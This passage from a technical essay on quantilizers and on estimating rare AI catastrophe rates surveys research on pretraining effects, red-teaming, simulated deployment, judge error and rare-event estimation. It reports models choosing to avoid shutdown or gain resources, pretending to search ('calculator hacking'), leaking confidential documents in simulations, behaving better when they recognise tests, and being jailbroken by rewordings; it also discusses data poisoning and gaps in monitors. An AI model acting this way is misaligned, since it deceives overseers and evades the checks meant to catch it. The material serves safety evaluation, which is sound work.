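Suppose the model assigns 99% probability to restarting a server and 1% to all other actions combined. If restarting scores best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 restarts the server, as the operator would have done. If every other action scores better, the quantilizer picks only from the remaining 1%, which contains the operator's unusual ideas, her lapses and the model's own errors. If the model's errors make up a tenth of that 1%, they also make up a tenth of the quantilizer's actions.

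One reply in the discussion was to vary the conditions of the prediction, for example by listing the options in a different order or imagining that the person had just thought of some random word. People often fail to take a good action because it didn't occur to them, so this could produce many sensible alternatives. However, some variations would make decisions worse, and the owner would need a catastrophe rate for people under those varied conditions. A model of many operators that doesn't know who is on duty has more natural variety, and the owner can estimate its p from those operators' pooled record.

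*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer, which selects from a model's outputs, is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful. This agrees with the bound, in which each additional bit of selection can double the harm.

### What pretraining text contains

A company's operator logs are usually too small to train a capable model from scratch, so developers start from a model pretrained on vast amounts of text, mostly from the web. This text differs in several ways from a record of what careful operators do.

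Some of the people who write the text in training data are malicious. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can plant content through public discussion features on other people's websites. It also presents a way to estimate how much of that content survives web crawling and developers' filters. The owner could not learn about such people from the server company's incident record, because they never worked there.

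Other text is fiction, including stories about machines that turn on their makers. Even factual writing over-represents failures, because a data loss may lead to dozens of articles while the millions of uneventful decisions around it lead to none.

Pretraining text also contains the output of earlier AI models. Ordinary users post some of it on the web, and developers add some deliberately. Human error rates don't apply to this text, and a model that learns from it may pick up habits that no operator has.

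A prompt can ask a pretrained model to continue as a careful operator would, but the model learned how such a person behaves from all of its pretraining text. If the prompt describes an AI assistant instead, what people have written about AI becomes relevant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data as text about AI or about menacing non-human minds.

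### Experiments that change the text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the training text about AI. One version learned from ordinary data and one from data without the text flagged as being about AI. For the other two, they added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. The harmful action usually offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any further training.

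| Pretraining data | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of text about well-behaved AI cut harmful choices by a factor of five in the first set of scenarios and almost seven in the second. If the rate of real catastrophes fell as much, the reduction would be equivalent to 2.3 to 2.7 bits of selection. Removing text about AI helped less. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without text about AI has hardly any examples of an AI facing a dangerous choice, whereas many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it.

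The evidence for the opposite effect is weaker. Documents about badly behaved AI raised harmful choices by only six percentage points in the first set and not at all in the second. A model guessing at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so 45% and 51% may partly reflect a small model's difficulty with the questions. Tice and colleagues also trained each version of the model only once. Choosing between two written options is very different from running servers, so none of these percentages can be used as p.

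The differences remained after all four versions had gone through the same fine-tuning. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with added good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, so an owner can't tell from the training text alone whether it will make a model more or less likely to choose harmful actions.

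*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also finds that pretraining text still affects a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. Replacing web text with safety-related text in the last part of pretraining reduced the erosion of a model's refusals from 11.8 to 7.2 on one set of harmful requests.

Fine-tuning on operators' logs should make a pretrained model act much more like the operators, but a small remaining difference could be enough to bring its catastrophe rate to the server owner's limit. Suppose the model still follows habits from its pretraining text in one decision out of 100,000, and a tenth of those decisions cause irreversible data loss. Its catastrophe rate is then at least one in a million, the highest the owner accepts, while its log loss on the operators' decisions is at most about 0.00001 nats higher than a perfect imitator's.

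## Rates from sampling a pretrained model

The owner can try to measure a model's catastrophe rate directly, since she can't infer it from the training loss. She chooses a set of situations, lets the model act in each, has a *judge* (a person or a program) decide which actions are harmful, and counts those. A model can make millions of decisions in a few weeks, so this sample can be far larger than any company's record of human decisions. If the situations match the agent's future work and the judge makes no mistakes, the share of harmful actions is an estimate of p, and if no actions are harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound on p. In practice, an error at any step can be larger than the selection budget.

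### Drawing actions and choosing situations

The tester has to draw actions from the same distribution that the quantilizer will select from. Many tests instead use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always continues with the most probable word, so they see one typical answer and miss the rare ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models trained to refuse them. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The 74% includes requests with only one harmful answer in 10,000 and would rise with more draws, so it is not a harm rate either.

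The rate also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways that kept its meaning. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer about once in 8 million draws, a rate they estimated by importance sampling because harmful answers were too rare to count directly. Under the worst of the 25 rewordings, the rate was 28%, a difference of 21 bits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar effect for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model gave harmful answers to none of 313 harmful requests in their plain form, but to 8.1% of them when they were rewritten as maths problems.

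An average over many situations is steadier than the rate for one prompt, but a few dangerous situations can still account for most of it. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of wiping a server in one situation out of 10,000 and is safe in all the others. Then the average rate p is one in 100,000. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen situations will miss the dangerous kind about nine times in ten, even if the tester draws a million actions in each. The tester would learn more by drawing one action in each of as many different situations as possible.

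### Searching for failures

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. It can find failures that ordinary sampling would miss for years, but it doesn't show how often they happen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated searches shift towards prompts that make the model fail, so the share of failures among the prompts they try no longer corresponds to the probability of failure in use.

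A failure found this way can still give a lower bound on p if the owner knows how common the situation is. Suppose a red team discovers that the agent wipes a server half the time when two customers have nearly identical names. If the operators' logs show that such names come up once in 10 million decisions, p is at least one in 20 million and the budget is at most 4.3 bits. Other dangerous situations may lower the budget further. To estimate p from the whole search, the tester would have to reweight every prompt by how often it occurs in real use.

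The two kinds of measurement can give very different results, as a comparison from OpenAI shows. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often GPT-5.4 produced forbidden content in ordinary ChatGPT use and on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows the rates for some of the categories.

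| Forbidden content | Share of challenging prompts | Rate per 100,000 replies in real use | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110 | 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39 | 150 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 14 | 1,200 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11 | 0 |

The ratio varies by a factor of 20, or 4.3 bits, even among the categories where the challenging prompts produced failures, so the owner can't divide a red-team result by a fixed ratio to get a rate. In the last category, the challenging prompts produced no failures, although the model did fail in real use.

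Some tests measure how often failures occur, but in situations designed to cause them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that does this. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. One AI agent writes scenarios meant to bring it out, and another simulates the user and the tools until the tested model shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the *elicitation rate* is the share that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

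Bloom distinguished ordinary models from versions instructed to behave oddly for nine of ten odd traits, and in the tenth case the ordinary model already had the trait. But the elicitation rate depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. For one trait, instructed and ordinary models differed by about 6 points when most models ran the conversations, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 ran them. When Gupta and colleagues varied how much the testing model reasoned, the ranking of the tested models on another behaviour also changed considerably. An owner could use Bloom to choose the safer of two imitators, but she can't use its elicitation rate as p.

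### Replaying real use

Estimating how often a model misbehaves in use requires situations from real use. Williams and colleagues take people's conversations with an earlier model, remove that model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. A judge model then labels the replacement for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. After release, the same judge labels the new model's real conversations, so anyone with access to those conversations can check the prediction.

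OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test of this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, or 0.6 bits. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

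For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated the rate in 12 categories and overestimated it in 7. All five errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind because they could lead an owner to apply too much selection. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

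To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This keeps the situations the same, so any remaining error comes from differences between the simulation and the real system. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Older conversations were also fairly informative. Replaying public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones raised the average error only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

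The method doesn't help much with catastrophes because it can't measure very low rates. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for rarer failures. Even one in 200,000 is five times the server owner's tolerance. Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of are even harder to detect. Williams and colleagues assumed they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in their audit. On that assumption, with about 700,000 conversations and up to ten new kinds, they could be 95% confident of noticing only those that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies.

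The server owner could replay her operators' logs in the same way. To support plain imitation, she would need 3 million different situations without a catastrophe, but her company has logged only 100,000 in ten years. Drawing 30 actions in each would give her 3 million draws but still only 100,000 situations. She would have to pool logs with other companies, and the test would then present the agent with their mix of situations instead of hers.

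### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss harmful actions and can raise false alarms. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The total share of flagged actions is

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose p is one in a million, and the judge catches every catastrophe but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions. In a million draws, it flags about one real catastrophe and 1,000 harmless actions. A tester who used the flagged share as the estimate of p would overestimate p about a thousandfold, or by 10 bits.

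If she knows how often the judge errs, she can solve the formula for p:

p = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works well for common conditions but badly for rare ones. If the tester believes the false-alarm rate is 0.001 and it is really 0.0011, her corrected estimate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. Even if she knew the false-alarm rate exactly, random variation in the number of false alarms would hide the real catastrophes in any sample of ordinary size. She would need about 4 billion draws for the real catastrophes, about 4,000 of them, to equal two standard deviations of the false-alarm count.

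Having people check every flagged action is much cheaper. In 3 million draws, the judge would raise about 3,000 false alarms, which a small team could review in a few weeks. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they will remove all the false alarms from the count.

Reviewing flags does nothing about the harmful actions that the judge misses. If n draws produce no confirmed catastrophe, the rule of three bounds p × sensitivity by 3/n, so the bound on p itself is

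3 / (n × sensitivity).

A judge that misses half the catastrophes doubles the upper bound on their rate, so the same draws support one fewer bit. For example, 24 million draws without a confirmed catastrophe would support 3 bits with a perfect judge, but only 2 bits with this one.

The tester can measure the judge's sensitivity by mixing known harmful actions into the sample and counting how many the judge catches. Checking a sample of unflagged actions wouldn't work, because harmful ones are too rare among them. If the judge catches all 40 planted actions, its sensitivity is at least 93% with 95% confidence. This bound applies to real harmful actions only if the planted ones are as hard to recognise. A planted command that wipes the customer database is easy to spot, but a real catastrophe might start with a script that is meant to delete unused storage and misidentifies which storage is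 unused.

Published checks of judge models are much less demanding than this. Gupta and colleagues compared several judges with human scores on 40 conversations. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those scores and agreed with them most often at the two ends of the scale. This correlation shows that the judge ranks conversations much as people do, but it doesn't give a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate. Forty conversations are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if all of them had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, the upper bound on that rate would be 7%.

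In OpenAI's simulation, the same judge labels the replayed conversations and the real ones. If it misses half of some kind of misbehaviour in both, the predicted and measured rates will match, but both will be half the true rate. The close match Williams and colleagues found is therefore evidence that the replays resemble real use, but little evidence that the judge is accurate. They note that for deceptive behaviour, the judge often relies on the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing in future models.

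### Harmful text and caused harm

Most of these tests count harmful text, but the owner needs the rate of harmful outcomes. Counting answers that give instructions for a crime overstates the harm, because the people who receive them may never use them. The count can also miss harm, because a command that deletes the only copy of a customer's records may look routine to a judge who reads only the command.

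A model that gives harmful answers less often may take harmful actions more often. *It's Just a Small Weapon* compares gpt-oss-20b with versions trained further on written rules. When harmful requests were disguised as maths problems, these versions gave harmful answers at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the original. But in simulated office scenarios, two of them took harmful actions, such as sending confidential documents to an outside address, in 9.6% and 6.5% of runs, compared with 2.4% for the original.

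Those actions were also simulated, because it would be irresponsible to run an untested agent on real systems to measure the damage. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents before release. The agents can look things up in real databases, but any tool that would change something returns an invented response in the correct format. These tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. They don't cover lasting changes or other side effects, which is where data loss happens.

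Williams and colleagues went further with coding agents, using about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. A language model simulated the tools and could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date, past responses from the same tools and read-only network services. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked this extra information.

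This is impressive, but it shows only that typical runs look real. If the simulator misrepresented one run in 10,000, the score would change by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A data loss might depend on such a run, for example one in which a backup job reports success without copying anything. A simulator trained on ordinary responses would probably report success too, and then simulate a successful restore.

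The server owner has a better option because she can copy her servers. She can let the agent work on the copies and count wrong deletions, and separately test how often her real backups fail to restore. If the failures have no common cause, she can multiply the two rates to get p, as with near misses. Each rate may be high enough to measure even when p is too low.

### Models before safety training

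Few studies have sampled pretrained models before any safety training, and most of them count offensive or harmful text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports what five such models wrote without a prompt. All five could produce a passage scoring above 0.5 for toxicity within 100 attempts, and most needed no more than 1,000 to exceed 0.9. These figures are not rates, because the highest score in a batch grows with the size of the batch. *OPT* (2022) reports Meta's test of another pretrained model on 10,000 prompts, with 25 continuations each. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations.

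Later studies measured how often pretrained models continue text that begins with a harmful request. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a baseline with standard pretraining continued 44% of the prompts, and a model whose pretraining included safety measures continued 11%. On the same prompts, the baseline model in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) had a rate of 9.9%. The two baselines differ by more than a factor of four, so one model's rate can't be assumed to hold for pretrained models in general, even on the same prompts.

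*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) includes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer every request and never trained to refuse harmful ones. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas, but because of that training it was no longer a plain pretrained model. Tice and colleagues' models were closer to what the owner needs, but they only chose between two written options. None of these studies let a pretrained model operate tools over a long task, so their figures can't give even a rough estimate of p for the servers. The owner would have to test her own model after fine-tuning it on operators' logs.

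### Models that recognise a test

A measured rate is too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, to 5.1% of replayed ones.

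A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs of conventional alignment tests, depending on the kind of test, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. Among the 16 models in the Bloom study, only Grok 4 and three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) made such remarks repeatedly.

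There is less evidence about how much this changes behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 favours itself when judging between options. The measured rate of favouritism rose slightly when they left out conversations that seemed unrealistic, that were invalid as tests, or in which the model showed awareness of being tested. This is consistent with the model behaving better when it recognises a test, but the three filters were applied together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of awareness.

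The effect could be very large. If an agent recognises 99% of test situations and never causes harm in those, the measured rate is a hundredth of the true one, and the owner overstates her budget by 6.6 bits. If it recognises only 5%, as in the replayed conversations, the error is less than a tenth of a bit. This second figure assumes that dangerous situations are no easier to recognise as tests than others, but they may well be easier, since a sudden emergency with a chance to destroy everything looks more like a test than an ordinary working day does.

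The models in these studies had all gone through extensive further training. A model trained only to imitate operators may be less likely to behave well just because it is being tested. However, operators are often more careful in a drill than on a real night shift, and a good model of them would copy that difference whenever a test resembled a drill. Testing the model on unedited logs from ordinary shifts reduces this risk. But it can't reveal a change in behaviour triggered by an event that isn't in the logs, such as the company gaining its millionth customer, because the model would act normally in every replayed situation whether or not it recognised the test.

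## Estimating rates too small to sample

The owner needs 24 million clean draws to show by direct sampling that a model's catastrophe rate is low enough for 3 bits of selection. Engineers and physicists routinely estimate the probabilities of rarer events from a few thousand simulations, and several groups have recently adapted these methods to language models. The methods need fewer draws because they use extra information about how failures happen. If that information is incomplete, the estimate is usually too low.

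### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Let D(a) be the probability that the model takes action a in some situation, and let h(a) be 1 if the action causes a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws from an altered model that takes each action with probability R(a). The catastrophe rate in that situation is

p = Σ D(a)h(a) = Σ R(a) × [D(a)/R(a)] × h(a).

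The two sums are equal because R(a) cancels. The tester can therefore draw N actions from the altered model, add up the weights D(a)/R(a) of those that cause a catastrophe, and divide by N. A ratio cap limits the inverse of this weight, R(a)/D(a).

Suppose the agent wipes a server once in 100 million decisions. The altered model makes every way of wiping a server 10 million times as likely, so it wipes a server once in ten decisions. In 1,000 draws from the altered model, the tester sees about 100 wipes, each with a weight of one in 10 million. The weights add up to about 0.00001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in 100 million. Direct sampling would need about 10 billion draws to produce 100 wipes.

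This works so well because the alteration raised every kind of wipe by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance / p² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the altered model's draws that end in catastrophe, and χ² measures how unevenly the alteration raised the probabilities of different catastrophes. In the example, r is 0.1 and χ² is zero, so the standard error is about 9% of p. The best altered model would take only catastrophic actions, in the same proportions as the original model. Its estimate would have zero variance, but nobody can build it without already knowing p.

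If the altered model makes one kind of failure more common and another rarer, the estimate can be wrong and still look precise. Suppose the agent can wipe a server in two ways. It runs a clean-up script on the wrong machine once in 100 million decisions, and it misreads a customer's request nine times in 100 million, so p is one in 10 million. The altered model runs the wrong script in one draw out of ten but misreads requests only once in a billion. In 1,000 draws, the tester sees about 100 script errors with identical weights and almost certainly no misread requests. She reports one in 100 million, a tenth of the true rate. Once in a million such tests, a misread request turns up with a weight of 90, and the estimate jumps to 9%. The method is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over endless repetitions equals the true rate, but nearly every test gives a tenth of that rate.

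Long outputs make the weights harder to control. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an output is a product over its tokens, and so is the weight:

weight = Π D(token | earlier tokens) / R(token | earlier tokens).

Suppose the natural logarithm of the ratio at each token varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over L tokens, a few very large weights dominate the average, and N draws contain about as much information as N × e^(−0.09L) equally weighted ones. That is 41% of the draws for 10 tokens, one in 8,100 for 100 tokens, and one in 10^39 for 1,000 tokens. An agent's task can run to many thousands of tokens, so a usable altered model has to leave the probabilities at nearly all of them unchanged.

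### From single tokens to whole answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the simplest form of the problem. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so the randomness came from the input, a string of tokens drawn independently from a fixed distribution such as English words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. Wu and Hilton picked events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true values with about 4.3 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one case of the most common event.

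Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than the alternatives they tried, and that all of these methods did better than direct sampling. But they tested only models with one, two or four layers. Importance sampling also has to find inputs that trigger the event, and its estimate is zero when it finds none. Wu and Hilton point out that having to find these inputs makes the method at least as hard as searching for failures in order to train them away.

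Angell and colleagues instead hold the request fixed and estimate how often the model's randomly drawn answers are harmful. They draw answers from an altered model, which is the original with its internal activations changed to make harmful answers more common. To keep the importance weights stable, the altered model can hand over to the original partway through an answer. Tokens written by the original have a probability ratio of exactly 1, so they don't change the weight. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. For example, it could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

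The check on these estimates used 10,000 direct draws per request, so it can't confirm rates far below one in 10,000. The estimate for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to one request, about one in 8 million, is 800 times lower. It may be right, but relying on it means assuming that the method stays accurate in a range where nobody has tested it. The method also needs some examples of the harmful behaviour to choose a good alteration, and these are hard to get when the behaviour is very rare.

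Yang and colleagues tried to do without such examples. They trained a copy of the model to make the event more likely, using a signal that is easier to measure than the event, and penalised the copy for departing from the original. The penalty grew automatically when the weights became too uneven. They tested this method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

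Most of these events consisted of the model producing a particular token somewhere in its next 10 to 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose these events because their true rates can be measured in another way. At every step, a language model computes the probability of every possible next token. If the target token's probabilities are added up step by step until it first appears, the average of that sum over ordinary runs is exactly the rate of the event. Even runs in which the token never appears therefore help to estimate the rate.

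With 128 draws per estimate after training, the 95th-percentile error averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude for the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, so about 19 out of 20 estimates were within a factor of 15 of the truth. Errors were larger on Gemma-2. The table shows how many draws GPT-2 needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten. The first two rows are averages over ten events each.

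| Event | True rate | Direct draws | Draws from the altered model | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen token within 10 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One chosen token within 50 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three chosen tokens in order, within 10 | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
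| Three chosen tokens in any order, within 10 | 1 in 270,000 | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

The savings were large, and they were greatest for the rarest events. They shrink in the lower rows partly because those events are more common, so direct sampling needs fewer draws. But the event in the last row needed more draws from the altered model than the one above it, although it is about three times as common. The altered model has to cover all six orders in which three tokens can come, and irreversible data loss can happen in many more ways than that.

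The training signal also has to cover every important way the catastrophe can happen. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. No simple signal captures that whole event, but the event requires a delete command, so rewarding delete commands is enough. This also rewards harmless deletions, but that only wastes draws. Missing some of the ways the catastrophe can happen is much worse. If the server agent could also lose data by overwriting a file or misconfiguring a backup, training on delete commands might make those routes even rarer in the altered model, and the tester would probably never see them.

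Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's errors either. If the judge wrongly flags one of 1,000 sampled actions, and that action has a weight of 1, the estimate rises by one in 1,000.

### Splitting

Splitting divides the path to a rare event into stages. Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with the catastrophe as the last. Then

p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₘ given Aₘ₋₁).

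A very small probability can be estimated as a product of larger probabilities, each large enough to measure. Usually the tester needs a score that shows how close each run came to the catastrophe. She makes 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and makes small random changes to those until she has 1,000 again, rejecting any change that lowers a run's score below the lowest of the 100 she kept. She repeats this until catastrophes are common among the runs. If that takes seven rounds, and 100 of the final 1,000 runs end in catastrophe, the estimate is 0.1^7 × 0.1, or one in 100 million. The calculation takes about 8,000 runs. If the runs at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 27% of the estimate.

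Each new run starts as a copy of a survivor, so the runs are not independent, and splitting can miss some routes to catastrophe. Suppose the score is the number of files an agent deletes. The survivors of the first round will all be runs with many deletions, and small changes to them will produce more deletions. A run that switches off the backups deletes nothing until much later. If no such run is among the first 1,000, later rounds are unlikely to find one, and the final estimate will leave out that route.

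A variant called *weighted ensemble*, which chemists use to simulate molecules, works on unfinished runs. If an agent selects the wrong storage volume, for example, the tester can make 100 copies of the run, give each a hundredth of its weight, and let them continue with different random choices. She also merges runs that seem unlikely to end in catastrophe, keeping one and giving it their combined weight. The total weight stays the same, so the estimate is unbiased even if the score predicts danger poorly. But with a poor score, she copies the wrong runs and may still see no catastrophe. She also needs to save and restore the servers in the middle of a task, which she could do with copies of the servers.

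Small random changes are harder to make to text than to numbers, because changing one word can change the whole meaning. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore do the splitting in *activation space*, where an activation is the list of numbers that a model computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. They fit a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then move through it in stages towards activations that would make the model choose the target token. The score that guides these stages is how far the target token is ahead of or behind its closest rival.

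They tested splitting on the events from Wu and Hilton's paper and compared it with that paper's methods. For the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods divides each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This recombination avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from one token to the next.

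The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu weighted errors. When they weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than recombination on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they weighted underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better. An owner who sets a selection budget should use the second weighting, so she might reasonably prefer recombination even though it was less accurate under the first.

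Splitting in activation space can also give wrong estimates because it measures probability under the fitted distribution, which may have the wrong shape far from ordinary activations. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of their most severe underestimates to this. The method may also reach activations that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu describe it as a diagnostic aid rather than a way to certify that a model is safe.

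Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to prompts instead. Their method, RARETRAP, uses a fixed procedure to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, so a small change in the numbers makes a controlled change in the prompt. Because the method needs only the model's replies, they could test two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as well as ten open ones. They estimated how often the models wrote extremely long replies and, for the open models, how often they repeated themselves endlessly. Some estimates took as few as 200 replies, whereas 200 ordinary replies without a failure could only put an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate.

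Splitting suits these two behaviours because length and repetition are natural scores that rise gradually. Different ways of generating the artificial prompts gave very different rates, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour happens in real use. To estimate p with such a method, the owner would need a way to change server situations slightly while preserving how often each kind really occurs.

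### Guided random walks

Physicists study rare arrangements of molecules by letting a simulation wander at random with a pull towards the unusual. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do the same with text. They start from an ordinary output, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. A fixed rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring those with a higher score s. After enough steps, the walk visits each output y with probability

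D(y) × e^(λs(y)) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the strength of the pull and Z(λ) is the average of e^(λs) over the model's ordinary outputs. Dividing the original probability by this one gives a weight of Z(λ)e^(−λs(y)). D(y) has cancelled, so the weight depends on the score alone and doesn't involve a long product over tokens.

In exchange, the tester has to estimate Z(λ). Dorman and colleagues run a series of walks with gradually stronger pulls and combine the results. Neighbouring walks visit some of the same scores, so the calculation can link extreme outputs to ordinary ones step by step. If two neighbouring walks barely overlap, the link between them is unreliable.

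Dorman and colleagues tried this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read. They scored difficulty with a standard reading-age formula based on word and sentence length. With about the same amount of generated text, the walks could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. But when they doubled the number of steps, some estimates for extreme scores changed by nearly 100%. They think those estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude, but they had no independent values to check them against.

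The walks can also find texts that score high for unintended reasons. Among the texts with the highest reading ages was a story about an animal whose name turned into dozens of repetitions of "ru", which the formula rates as very difficult because they form one extremely long word. This is a real failure of the model, but estimating how often the model writes like a lawyer would require a different score.

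Yang and colleagues compared the walks with their own method on events with known rates. They gave the walks 1.38 times the computing budget of one of their own estimates, including the training. The walks were accurate for moderately rare events but found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000. According to Yang and colleagues, this is because each step changes only part of the current output, so the walk has trouble reaching a group of outputs unlike everything around it.

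This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and used a limited budget, so longer walks or a better score might estimate smaller rates. But Dorman and colleagues themselves say that events absent from nearly all outputs need a smoothly varying substitute as the score. One in 100,000 is ten times the server owner's tolerance. Comparing several walks might not reveal the problem, because walks that start from ordinary outputs can agree closely and all miss the same isolated catastrophe.

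### Extrapolating from the worst cases

The methods so far try to produce the rare event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure the riskiest inputs in a small test and predict how much riskier the worst input will be in a larger set. They give each input a probability x, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question, and convert this to a score

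ψ = −ln(−ln x).

For many kinds of distribution, the theory of extreme values implies that the upper tail is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The share of inputs with a score above ψ is then given by

ln(share) = b − cψ.

Jones and colleagues fit b and c to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n inputs should have a share of about 1/n, so its predicted score is (ln n + b)/c. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, which has such a tail.

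Suppose the owner tests her agent in 1,000 situations. In the worst one it wipes a server with probability 10^−6, and in the tenth worst with probability 10^−8. If we draw the line through just these two points for simplicity, the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time the number of situations grows tenfold. The probability of a wipe in the worst situation should then be 10^−4.5 among 10,000 situations and about 10^−3.4, or one in 2,400, among 100,000.

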